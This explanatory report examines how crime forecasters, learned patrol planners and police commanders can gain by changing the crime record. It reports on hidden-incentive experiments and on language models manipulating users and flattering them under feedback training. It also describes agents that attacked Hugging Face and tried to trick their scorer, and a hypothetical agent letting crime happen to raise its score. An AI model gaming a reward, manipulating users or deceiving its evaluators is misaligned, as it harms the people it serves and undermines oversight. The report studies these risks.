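In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Both average zero and the score is squared error, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the expected error in the next round, so it lowers the total over the two rounds whenever that variance is clearly above 0.25. The equivalent in policing would be overstating the risk on one street tonight because the patrols will make another street's records more regular next month.

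Ordinary training moves each guess towards the number that just came up. This pulls both guesses to zero, no matter how much a high guess would help later.

The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other ("defecting"), but both do better if neither does ("cooperating") than if both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

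| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but costs a full point in the next round, so constant cooperation averages 0 while constant defection averages −1/2. The researchers set the training to count only the present reward, so the learner ought to defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it means giving up reward now to be in a better position later.

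The learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a standard training method, adjusted this number, making an action more likely when a good reward followed it. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited the later benefit in either test.

### Adding population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training:

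1. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the problem.
2. After a set number of steps, the outer loop compares their scores on the latest step.
3. It overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, including everything those have learned.
4. It randomly changes the learning rates, which control how far each correction moves a learner, and training resumes.

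With this addition, learners often failed both tests. The failures occurred only with large populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and frequent copying. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to give up reward now and benefit later, and frequent copying gives that behavior more chances to spread.

Population-based training is an unusually strong outer loop. Most tuning methods choose only settings such as the learning rate, but this one also copies the fitted parameters many times during a single run. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary tuning would expose the incentive as easily.

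### Longer time scales and lucky positions

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop made copies after every step, so that each comparison used one reward. This suggests that cooperation doesn't depend on the obvious explanation, which is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the training inside it.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. A learner's reward depends on its previous move, which was probably the same as its present one, so cooperators tend to be in a good position already and score well even on a single step.

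The paper's appendix has an example with five learners that is easy to continue by hand. All five cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting and earns 1/2. The outer loop then copies the defector over another learner. That learner also earns 1/2 in its first round of defecting, because it cooperated the round before. A round later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the others still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors. Five rounds after the switch, all five learners cooperate again.

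The researchers tested the two explanations in separate experiments. To test the time scale, they used an outer loop that maximised the total reward over an interval. Some cooperation appeared, but only when the interval was longer than one step. To test correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, it counted only immediate rewards and picked an action at random 10 per cent of the time.

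If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. This can make cooperating look about as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner kept cooperating most of the time, and its estimated values for the two moves were both near −0.07. In some runs, the pattern continued for 50,000 steps without ending.

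The Q-learning failures occurred only from a contrived start. The researchers gave each learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without that setup, every learner defected. The runs show that a method counting only immediate rewards can still end up favouring later ones, but not that this happens often.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, calls the Q-learning result somewhat surprising. It favours understanding a training process in much more depth before ruling out an incentive to look beyond the current episode.

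### The simulated news site

The third experiment is closer to a commercial product. A small neural network predicts which article each user will click and uses its predictions to choose which article to show at the top. There are ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top makes that type of user more interested in its topic. Users come back more often if the top article interests them and less often if it doesn't.

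The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 recommenders on 20 copies of the site. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate. This made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Some drift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left.

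More accurate recommenders might cause more drift anyway, so the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Below 60 per cent accuracy, those with the outer loop caused less drift than the others, and above 60 per cent they caused more. Krueger and colleagues infer that only strong recommenders respond to the incentive. But visitors of a single type are easier to predict, so drift may cause high accuracy as well as result from it. The results held only if the mix of visitors changed faster than their interests did.

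The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the learner that made the sacrifice. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

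On the news site, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site had become different from one another, so a recommender that suited one could be wrong for the next.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses past data to estimate how a recommender will change its users' preferences, then compares that with the change under random recommendations. In a simulation, the estimates worked almost as well as knowing the true rules for how preferences changed. A police department could similarly estimate how its records would have developed under randomly placed patrols, though it would need to run some random patrols to do so.

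### A thought exercise with ten police districts

The vendor imagined in the first section uses much the same design. It runs ten versions of a forecaster in ten districts and copies the best one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the districts have equal crime, and each version flags 20 blocks a night for officers to patrol. Nine versions move their flags to follow the latest reports, and 5 per cent of their flags are hits. The tenth uses a longer history of reports, so its flags seldom move. Its hit rate is only 4 per cent in the first month, but its officers get to know the same blocks and find more crime there, which raises the rate to 7 per cent in the second and third months.

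After 90 nights each version has flagged 1,800 blocks. The nine average 90 hits each, and the tenth should have about 108. The highest of the nine totals will be about 104 by chance, so the tenth version will probably have the most hits, but only narrowly. If the vendor counts only the last month, as population-based training counted only the last step, the tenth should have about 42 hits against about 38 for the highest of the others, because its poor start is no longer counted. The vendor then copies the tenth version to the other nine districts, and discovered incidents rise across the city.

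All five conditions hold here, even though each version only fits its forecasts to past records. Officers follow the flags, and the patrols change the records used to compute the score. The score covers enough time for later gains to outweigh the poor start, and the difference is large enough for selection to act on. More recorded crime also means more hits.

Real districts differ far more than these. If one had enough crime to give any forecaster a hit rate of 8 per cent, the vendor would probably copy whichever version happened to run there. That version would also lose part of its advantage in a new district, because the officers who know the old district's blocks would stay there.

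Moving every version to another district each week would help with both problems. Each version would work in all ten districts over ten weeks, and the tenth version would leave a district before it could benefit from its poor start there. But sergeants would get a map from a different version every week, and the districts might become less alike, as the news sites did.

### How vendors and police departments select software

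The selection that police software actually goes through is much weaker:

| Selection process | Candidates | How often it selects | Do a candidate's own effects count towards its score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, simple tests | 10 to 1,000 | As often as every step | Yes |
| Population-based training, news site | 20 | Every ten steps | Yes |
| Vendor's test on held-back records | Several versions | At each rebuild | No |
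| Department's contract decision | A few products | Perhaps once a year | Yes, along with everything else that affects crime |

A vendor that tests its models on held-back records, as HunchLab's did, can test as many candidates over as many rounds as its computers allow. But none of the candidates directed the patrols that shaped those records, so testing even a million versions would only find a model that matches the records more closely.

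Over several rebuilds, a weaker effect could still arise from correlation, as it did with Q-learning. If patrols sent by the version in use have added incidents to the records, as in HunchLab's case, such a test favours similar versions. If the patrols prevented the forecast crimes instead, the version looks inaccurate and the vendor replaces it. Versions that add to the records would therefore tend to last. This is an inference from how such tests work, and no one has observed it in police software. The process also would not search for the version that adds the most, just as the monthly refit on Ash Street did not search for a better street.

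A police department that renews or cancels a contract judges the software partly by its effects, but it has very little data. Suppose a city's recorded crime varies by about 5 per cent from year to year for other reasons, and one product lowers it by 2 percentage points more than another. A conventional statistical test would need nearly 100 years of results with each product to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Departments also consider other things, such as price, and when they use crime figures, they usually favour software that seems to lower them.

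A vendor would come much closer to the 2020 design if it tried different settings in different cities and kept those with the best live hit rates. None of the vendors described so far is known to have done this.

### Later experiments with language models

More recent experiments use language models, which can also learn from text that earlier versions produced. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this strengthens a model's quirks. The researchers gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity, then trained each new generation on its predecessor's output.

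When each generation started again from the original model and imitated the previous generation's text, the trait usually persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one experiment with chat responses, the trait grew with 24 starting examples but faded with 26.

The trait did grow reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own latest responses to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. The preference for newer responses was built into the experiment, so the result doesn't show that real users would create the same preference.

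Roe and colleagues' results count against the idea that any system trained on its own output will drift to an extreme. They are less reassuring about patrols, because patrols add new incidents to the records, while a model that imitates its own text has nothing new to learn from.

Selecting which outputs to imitate makes a bigger difference. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had a small language model attempt 1,000 planning puzzles of each of three kinds, kept only the correct solutions, and trained the next generation on them. By the fifth generation, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles of each kind. Corrêa and colleagues also prove that imitating only the successes is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If users share a chatbot's good answers online and a later model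 learns from them, the users' choices act as a reward that no developer specified. The experiment used a program to check the answers, so it doesn't show what real users would reward.

A police vendor could create such a reward by training a planner to imitate only the past patrols that led to a recorded crime, which may seem sensible. Suppose the planner starts by dividing patrols equally between Ash Street, where 35 per cent lead to a record, and Birch Street, where 50 per cent do. Out of 100 patrols on each street, the vendor keeps 35 from Ash and 50 from Birch, so the next version sends 59 per cent of patrols to Birch. If each version learns only from the latest patrols, Birch's share then rises to 67 per cent, 74 per cent and eventually almost 100. Unlike the monthly refit, this planner moves towards Birch even if it starts with most of its patrols on Ash. It has a live score, although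 the vendor may think of the selection as cleaning the data.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the reward is explicit and no outer loop is needed. The researchers trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and users who try it have a good experience and give higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. It learned to change what users did because doing so raised its score, which is very close to the thought experiment. But the researchers call this setting unrealistic, since they had arranged for the harmful choice to please the user.

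In another setting, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the users who would reward it, even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, and behaved normally with the rest. Similarly, a patrol planner that inflated the records on a few blocks might look normal in citywide figures.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Unwanted behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons, but often from a very low level. For one model, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. The simulated audiences had fixed profiles, so the models learned to suit them and could not change them.

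The best-known real case concerns a chatbot that flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal. Some experts had raised concerns about the chatbot's style, but OpenAI went ahead because its tests, including small trials with users, looked good. The model may not have changed anybody's preferences, though, since people may have rated it well simply because they liked being flattered.

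## Patrol planners trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a program for the effects of a whole sequence of decisions, much as training a chatbot on users' ratings rewards it for the effects of its answers. Researchers have used it to train programs that send police cars around a city. Unlike HunchLab's allocator, which followed a fixed rule, these programs learn their rule from the results of their decisions.

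The program observes a state, such as the position of every car and the calls that are waiting. It takes an action, such as moving a car one street north, and receives a reward, such as a penalty for each minute a caller waits. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 35 per cent as much as one now. If γ is 0.99, it counts 90 per cent as much.

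Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with a learner that counted only immediate rewards, but the method can also take later rewards into account. The program estimates the discounted total reward that will follow each action. For example, it might estimate −20 for moving a car north. It makes the move, a caller waits four minutes (a reward of −4), and the best action from the new position has an estimate of −15. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this gives a value of −4 + 0.9 × (−15), or −17.5, so the program raises its estimate for the move towards −17.5. Later rewards thus affect the estimates for earlier actions. PredPol's daily fitting did not include this step.

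### Two planners that shorten response times

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch* (Repasky, Wang and Xie, 2024) simulates part of southwest Atlanta as 154 points on a map, divided into three beats with one car each. Each step lasts about a minute. Every free car stays put or moves to a neighbouring point in its beat, and a dispatcher then matches free cars to waiting calls. The reward is minus the response times of the calls dispatched in that step, with a further penalty if a call drops out of a full queue. The discount factor is 0.9 per step, so a delay an hour from now counts less than 0.2 per cent as much as a delay now.

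Repasky and colleagues used about 90,000 real calls from 2009 to 2012 to estimate where calls come from. When the simulated cars copied two days of actual patrol movements and took calls in order of arrival, the average response time was 11.7 minutes. Learning where to patrol reduced it only to 11.3 minutes, while learning which car to dispatch reduced it to 9.5 and learning both reduced it to 9.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from dispatching, although learning both also reduced the number of dropped calls. The researchers do not report that any police force has used their method.

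They also used an outer loop, although they don't call it one. They saved versions of the planner during training and kept the one with the lowest average response time over 100 simulated runs. If those runs were as long as those in the final tests, each covered about three and a half days. So the process as a whole could favour effects that the discount factor had made negligible in the planner's own training.

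*Reinforcement Learning Approach to Solve Dynamic Bi-objective Police Patrol Dispatching and Rescheduling* (Joe, Lau and Pan, 2022) describes a program that plans police patrols over a 12-hour shift. Whenever an incident occurs, the program chooses which team to send and when that team should leave, and rewrites the teams' patrol schedules to fill the gaps. The discount factor is 0.99 per incident, so the program gives weight to outcomes throughout the shift, but it gives none to anything after the shift ends.

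The reward combines response times with patrol presence. Presence is roughly the share of the shift that teams spend patrolling, minus a penalty for neglected areas. The reward equals the new presence multiplied by 1 for an on-time response, 0.5 for a late one and 0 for none, minus the old presence. If a call lowers presence from 0.80 to 0.78, the reward is −0.02 for an on-time response and −0.41 for a late one. The planner will therefore give up a fair amount of patrolling to arrive on time.

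The planner raised the rate of on-time responses by 18, 37 and 34 per cent in three simulated police sectors and lowered it by 5 per cent in the fourth and smallest, compared with a version that considered only the immediate reward. The common practice of sending the nearest free team did at least as well as the planner in one of the four sectors. Joe and colleagues invented the incidents because the real data are classified. One of them worked for the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, a government body in Singapore. They wrote that they were working with security agencies on further evaluation, but they report no use on real patrols.

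### Incidents that patrols can't change

Both planners can move officers, and both get a reward that depends on where the officers are. But the researchers set the incident rates in advance, so patrols can affect how long a caller waits but not whether anybody calls. In the simulations, a parked patrol car doesn't deter burglars, and officers don't come across drug sales.

Training on a fixed log of real incidents would have the same limit. Joe and colleagues suggest training on historical data of this kind to ease deployment. If the log contains a burglary on Elm Street at 9.14 p.m., the simulator produces it at 9.14 p.m. wherever the patrol cars are. A planner trained this way cannot learn to inflate crime, even with a larger neural network or a discount factor of 1, because nothing it does in training adds an incident.

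Using the planner in a real city would not change this if training had already finished. Officers would deter some offences and discover others, but the planner would no longer be learning. If the department retrained it each year on the latest log, that would create a loop like PredPol's, but each round of training would still treat its log as given.

A fixed log can also contain old biases. In *Learning to Send Reinforcements*, a 2023 extension that lets sectors lend each other teams, Joe and Lau warn that historical patrols may reflect the authorities' view of an area and that emergency calls come more often from privileged or educated people. They suggest removing or correcting such data before training. That would address bias in the starting records, which is a separate problem from the planner learning to create records.

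If patrols affected the number of calls in the Atlanta simulator, the planner would earn more reward when there were fewer calls, because each call adds waiting time. It might learn to deter crime, or to send officers where their presence discourages people from calling.

### Rangers, snares and a reward for finding them

*Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) describes LIZARD, a program that decides how much effort anti-poaching rangers spend in each one-kilometre square of a protected area. The reward is the number of squares where rangers detect poaching, mostly by finding snares.

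LIZARD is a multi-armed bandit, like the tactic learner that Azavea proposed for HunchLab. For each level of effort in each square, it adds a bonus to the average result so far:

√(3 log *t* / 2*n*)

where *t* is the number of days so far and *n* is how often rangers have tried that level of effort there. On day 100, the bonus is 1.31 after four tries and 0.37 after fifty. The average result lies between 0 and 1, so rarely tried options look promising until the rangers have tested them. To save time, the program assumes that squares with similar features, such as forest cover and distance from a river, give similar results.

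Xu and colleagues built their simulator from patrol data from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is a fixed plan based on about two months of past patrols and 100 is the best possible plan. After 500 simulated days, LIZARD scored between 71 and 93 in four settings, and the best competing method scored between 49 and 68. They described use in the field as the next step.

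In this simulator, LIZARD learns to raise the number of recorded offences. It controls where rangers go, it tries different deployments, and its reward rises when they record more offences. It meets all five conditions if "inflating crime" means adding records. This is harmless because rangers remove the snares they find, so each detection is useful in itself. A planner with the same reward for city patrols could send officers wherever they would find the largest number of minor offences.

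But LIZARD can't learn to let poaching grow so that rangers have more to find. Its simulator fixes the chance of a detection for each square and level of patrol effort, and yesterday's patrol doesn't affect where the simulated poachers go today.

Evidence from Uganda suggests that real poachers respond to patrols. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) reports that patrols deterred poaching in the next period but that poachers moved to neighbouring areas. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) gives the estimates, based on seven years of patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park. One unit of patrol effort, on the paper's standardised scale, multiplied the odds of detecting poaching by about 2.9 in the same month and by about 0.85 in the next. So patrols increased recorded offences at first and reduced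 them later. Rangers chose their own routes, so these figures are less reliable than those from a randomised trial.

The 2021 paper trains a patrol planner called MIRROR in a simulator where patrolling a square lowers the chance of poaching there the next month and raises it in the surrounding squares. Nobody knows exactly how attractive each square is to poachers, so one learner plans patrols while another searches for the attractiveness values under which the plan would fall furthest short of the best possible one. The goal is a plan whose worst shortfall is small. MIRROR had a smaller worst shortfall than the four alternatives in every simulated setting, with simulations that usually covered five months. The researchers tested it only in simulation.

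MIRROR has an incentive to change what poachers do, whereas the Atlanta planner has none to change what its callers do. But MIRROR's reward is the number of animals left at the end, not the number of detections, so it gains by reducing poaching. A program with LIZARD's reward and MIRROR's simulator would have an incentive to keep some poachers active.

### Two districts over two nights

An invented example shows the possible effect of that combination. On Friday night and again on Saturday night, the planner sends one patrol to either East or West. Residents of East make 10 calls a night and residents of West make 6. The planner earns a point for each incident that officers handle in the district they are patrolling.

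With a fixed log of calls, the best plan is to stay in East. In a second version, officers also discover offences themselves. They discover 2 a night in East. In West, which has an open drug market, they discover 8 on Friday and 12 on Saturday, when the market is busier. In a third version, dealers who see the police on Friday stay away on Saturday, so officers who return to West discover only 4 offences.

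| Friday, then Saturday | Points for calls only | Points for calls and discoveries | Same, if patrols deter dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, East | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| East, West | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| West, East | 16 | 26 | 26 |
| West, West | 12 | 32 | 24 |

Adding discoveries only to the simulator wouldn't change the best plan, because the planner would get no points for them. If the reward also counts discoveries, the best plan moves both patrols to West, which has fewer calls. If the simulator also includes deterrence, the best plan is to patrol East on Friday, leaving the drug market alone, and go to West on Saturday, when there is more to find.

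This last plan comes close to the original thought experiment. A planner that counted only Friday's points would go to West, for 14 points instead of 12. A planner that also counts Saturday's points goes to East on Friday, which loses 2 points, and then earns 18 in West on Saturday instead of 12 in East. If γ is the discount for one night, it does this whenever 12 + 18γ is more than 14 + 12γ, or when γ is above one third. It doesn't create the drug market, but it allows sales that a Friday patrol would have prevented, because those sales lead to a higher score.

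The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. A discount factor of 0.9 per minute, as in the Atlanta simulation, shrinks a reward 24 hours away to practically nothing, so the planner itself would never wait for Saturday's reward. An outer loop that kept whichever version of the planner handled the most incidents over several days could still select one that happened to patrol East first.

Simulation also removes the main obstacle to learning such a plan. In the earlier examples with real patrols, estimating how patrols change the records took thousands of nights. Repasky and colleagues used 1.25 million simulated moves in each round of patrol training. But a planner can only discover effects that the simulator's builders have put into it. They must measure or assume how offenders and officers respond, and a planner may learn to exploit a wrong assumption.

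### The Sarasota pilot

In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida (USF) started a pilot with the police in Sarasota, Florida. USF's launch announcement describes software that forecasts where crime will happen. The police chief and deputy chief use the forecasts to help decide where officers go, so the software is not one of these learned planners, although the announcement mentions "real-time patrol planning".

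The university's later report on the results describes the same arrangement. The researchers built the models from ten years of crime data and shared forecasts with the department's leaders, who sent officers to the predicted hotspots for a month. Neither account mentions a program that learns a deployment policy or receives a reward for what happens after a patrol. On this evidence, Sarasota's system belongs in the same category as PredPol and HunchLab's forecaster.

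USF reports that total crime in Sarasota fell by 19.6 per cent after adjusting for seasons and longer-term trends, with the largest drops in areas that got extra officers and some improvement nearby. The figure comes from the team that built the tool, and the report describes neither a comparison group nor a random choice of hotspots. It is also much larger than the 7.4 per cent estimated in the Los Angeles trial of PredPol, which covered only the crimes the program targeted. An unusually quiet month could account for some of the fall.

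The team planned another field experiment for autumn 2026, along with further work on the model. If it tested several versions on the street and kept the one with the best results, that selection would be an outer loop scored on real-world results. Judging by how USF presents the pilot, the best result would be the largest fall in crime, so the loop would favor versions that lowered recorded crime.

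### Putting a language model in charge

The planners above have no information about policing beyond their training data and simulators. A department could instead use an agent built on a general language model, which would read the crime reports, write the patrol plan and revise it every day. Such a model is trained on a vast amount of text, very likely including criminology and criticism of predictive policing. It could predict, without experimenting with patrols, that officers sent to an open drug market will record more drug offences.

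This would largely meet the learnability condition. The agent would have a model of how patrols, offenders and records affect one another, although it wouldn't have learned it from patrol data. It could still misjudge a particular city, because it couldn't work out from general knowledge how much crime patrols there deter compared with how much they uncover.

Knowing how to inflate the records doesn't give the agent a reason to do so. If its training is over and the department asks only for tonight's patrol plan, no score depends on tonight's records. But the department could give it a reason by telling it to raise the number of incidents handled this quarter, which would set a goal and a three-month horizon. A conventional planner would need training with a suitable reward to pursue that goal, but a capable language-model agent might work out in an afternoon how to meet it. It might also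 be able to do more than move cars, since its plan could tell officers which offences to look for.

There is some evidence that agents can pursue a high score at the expense of the task. METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face seemed to act largely out of interest in how their scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes their long efforts to trick it. Those agents were working on a hacking test, so their behaviour is weak evidence about patrol planning. A language model might also know enough to recognise that the police want less crime, and could warn them that their target rewards something else.

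Researchers could easily test this by describing East and West to an agent and asking for a plan. If they asked it to maximise the number of incidents handled, choosing East and then West would show only that it can do the arithmetic. A more revealing test would ask the agent to reduce drug dealing and mention that the department will judge it by incidents handled. If the agent still left the market alone on Friday, but patrolled it when discoveries no longer counted towards its score, it would be letting crime happen to raise that score.

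## Police performance targets: which reward signals pay for changing the crime record

An automated planner told to raise the number of incidents handled would be in a similar position to a police commander. A commander decides where officers go, supervises what they write down, and answers to superiors who judge the district by its figures. Commanders can already see how those figures could improve without any change in crime, while a planner might need training runs to discover this. The actions of some commanders are therefore good evidence of how a capable agent behaves when its score comes from the crime record.

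### New York, and England and Wales

The best-known system of this kind is CompStat, which the New York Police Department introduced in the early 1990s. The department collects up-to-date crime figures, uses them to decide where to send officers, and questions precinct commanders about the results at regular meetings. Commanders were under pressure to show that serious crime had fallen.

In 2008 the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired police officers ranked captain or above. Of the 491 who answered, more than 100 said they knew of ethically inappropriate changes to crime reports. One method was to search online for a price below $1,000 for the stolen goods, so that the theft could be recorded as a lesser offense that CompStat didn't count instead of a felony.

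We can't tell from the survey how many reports were false, and several officers may have had the same case in mind. The department disputed the survey, citing two outside studies that had found its own figures reliable. After whistleblowers came forward, the department commissioned an independent review, which recommended stronger internal oversight.

In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales compared the crimes the public had reported with those the police had recorded. It estimated that 19 per cent of reported crimes, more than 800,000 a year, were missing from the records. The missing share was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences.

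The inspectors blamed poor supervision and officers' ignorance of the recording rules as well as targets. In a survey of police staff, 39 per cent of those who made recording decisions said that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions.

Missing records don't create a false fall in crime if the missing share stays the same from year to year. But they do make a force look worse when it starts recording more honestly. A force that goes from recording 81 per cent of reported crimes to recording 90 per cent will show an 11 per cent rise in crime, even if the number of reported crimes hasn't changed.

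### Washington, DC

In July 2025 the public learned that the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington had suspended a district commander accused of changing crime statistics. The next month President Trump called the city's figures fake and took temporary control of the department. The inquiries that followed were partisan, and their findings conflict on what the same witnesses meant.

The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), written by Republican staff, draws on interviews with one suspended and seven serving commanders. They described briefings five times a week where the police chief, Pamela Smith, and her deputies questioned them about crime in their districts. Some said they could be publicly humiliated or transferred over bad figures. One commander recalled being called to the front to explain roughly 13 robberies within a day, and feeling accused of committing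 them.

The department publishes a daily count of nine types of offence. The same commander testified that a rise in these offences upset the leadership more than a rise in other crimes. The easiest way to please the leadership was therefore to record an offence as a type not on the published list.

The interviews contain two examples. In one, a senior officer told a commander to record a shooting that hit nobody as endangerment with a firearm instead of assault with a dangerous weapon. The department publishes the assault category but not the endangerment one. In the other, a commander found reports of break-ins recorded as unlawful entry and theft, which kept them out of the burglary count.

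The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) quotes the same eight commanders in support of the opposite conclusion. All of them said that crime had fallen since 2023, and several denied any pressure to downgrade offences. The commander who described the burglary reports also said that hiding crime would lead the chief to move officers from the district to one with higher figures. So commanders had some incentive to keep their figures high as well as low. The Democrats also cite a leaked draft from federal prosecutors, which found only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm. None of the six should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, but ten cases of aggravated assault should have been.

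Those small numbers cover only two types of offence. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said her office had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and found a "significant number" misclassified in ways that made crime look lower. The Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges* (2025) reports that she brought no charges.

The department placed 13 officers on leave as a result of its own investigation (Lybrand, 2026, *13 DC police officers placed on leave*). The findings remain unpublished, but NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* describes a copy. Investigators accuse several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. They did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify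 a crime, and she denies manipulating the figures. A lawyer for one of the captains told Gathright and Davies that some of the accused had only corrected mistakes (*Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*).

Crime almost certainly did fall. Police can't easily downgrade a homicide, and homicides fell by 53 per cent in two years, from 274 in 2023 to 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*. Manipulation could still have exaggerated the fall in other crimes. If offences fall by 20 per cent and the police also move 5 per cent of the remaining offences out of the published categories, the published figure falls by 24 per cent.

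These commanders meet four of the five conditions more fully than any crime forecaster in use. They control patrols and can influence the records. Their superiors judge them by new figures at the briefings and over the year. They don't need experiments to learn which changes help, since anyone who knows the nine types of offence the department publishes can work it out. The only difference from the thought experiment is the direction, since their score improves when recorded crime falls.

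### What an automated planner would gain from

A planner that learned from rewards could face pressure to raise or lower recorded crime. In an invented example, a city records 50 crimes in a month, 5 of them inside the boxes the planner has flagged. The planner's score is the share of recorded crime inside the boxes, so it starts at 10 per cent. Patrols in the boxes then discover 5 more offences that nobody would have reported. The boxes now contain 10 of 55 recorded crimes, so the score rises to 18.2 per cent even though offending has not changed.

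If the city instead rewarded a fall in recorded crime, discovering those 5 offences would count as a 10 per cent rise. Leaving 5 of the original 50 crimes out of the records would count as a 10 per cent fall, again with no change in offending.

The table compares five possible rewards. It leaves out squared error, whose direction depends on how common the crime is.

| Reward | How to raise it without reducing crime | Effect on recorded crime |
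|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded crime inside flagged boxes | Discover more offences inside the boxes | Up |
| Arrests or stops per patrol hour | Look for offences that are quick to find, such as drug possession | Up |
| Fall in recorded crime | Reclassify offences, discourage reports, or keep officers away from places where they would discover offences | Down |
| Fall in emergency calls | Discourage people from calling | Down |
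| Fall in crime measured by victim surveys | Displace crime to people or places the survey leaves out | No consistent direction |

A planner rewarded for the share of crime inside its boxes could also try to suppress records of crime outside them, but this is much less effective. To raise the share from 10 to 18.2 per cent, it would have to remove about half of the 45 crimes recorded outside the boxes, whereas it could get the same result by finding 5 more offences inside them.

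Stops are even easier to increase than arrests, because an officer can stop someone who has done nothing wrong. A planner rewarded for stops per hour would learn to send officers wherever there are plenty of people to stop, whether or not there is much crime.

Emergency calls come from the public, so police can't lower the count by reclassifying them. But people call less if they expect a slow response or fear the officers who will come. A reward for fewer calls would have counted Milwaukee's estimated loss of 22,200 calls after the beating of Frank Jude as a success. A planner might discover the effect of slow responses by sending cars late to certain areas, though its planning horizon would have to be long enough for residents to give up calling.

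Victim surveys count crimes whether or not anyone reported them, so a planner scored on them gains nothing by reclassifying crimes or discouraging reports. But household surveys miss thefts from shops and attacks on people who are homeless, so the planner could still gain by protecting homes and letting crime shift to these victims. Recorded crime might then rise or fall, depending on how often the new victims call the police.

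How a planner could change the crime record depends on what it controls. A program that only moves patrol cars can't have a burglary recorded as something else, as a commander can, unless the department also lets software draft or classify its reports. But if the program were rewarded for falling recorded crime, it could still keep officers away from an open drug market, where they would add offences to the records.

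When a target rewards a fall in recorded crime, a department that keeps faking the fall must also leave out a larger share of crimes each year, which becomes easier for an outsider to notice. Suppose offending stays constant and a department shows a false 10 per cent fall every year. After two years it must leave 19 per cent of crimes unrecorded, which is by coincidence the share the inspectors estimated for England and Wales. After five years the share is 41 per cent.

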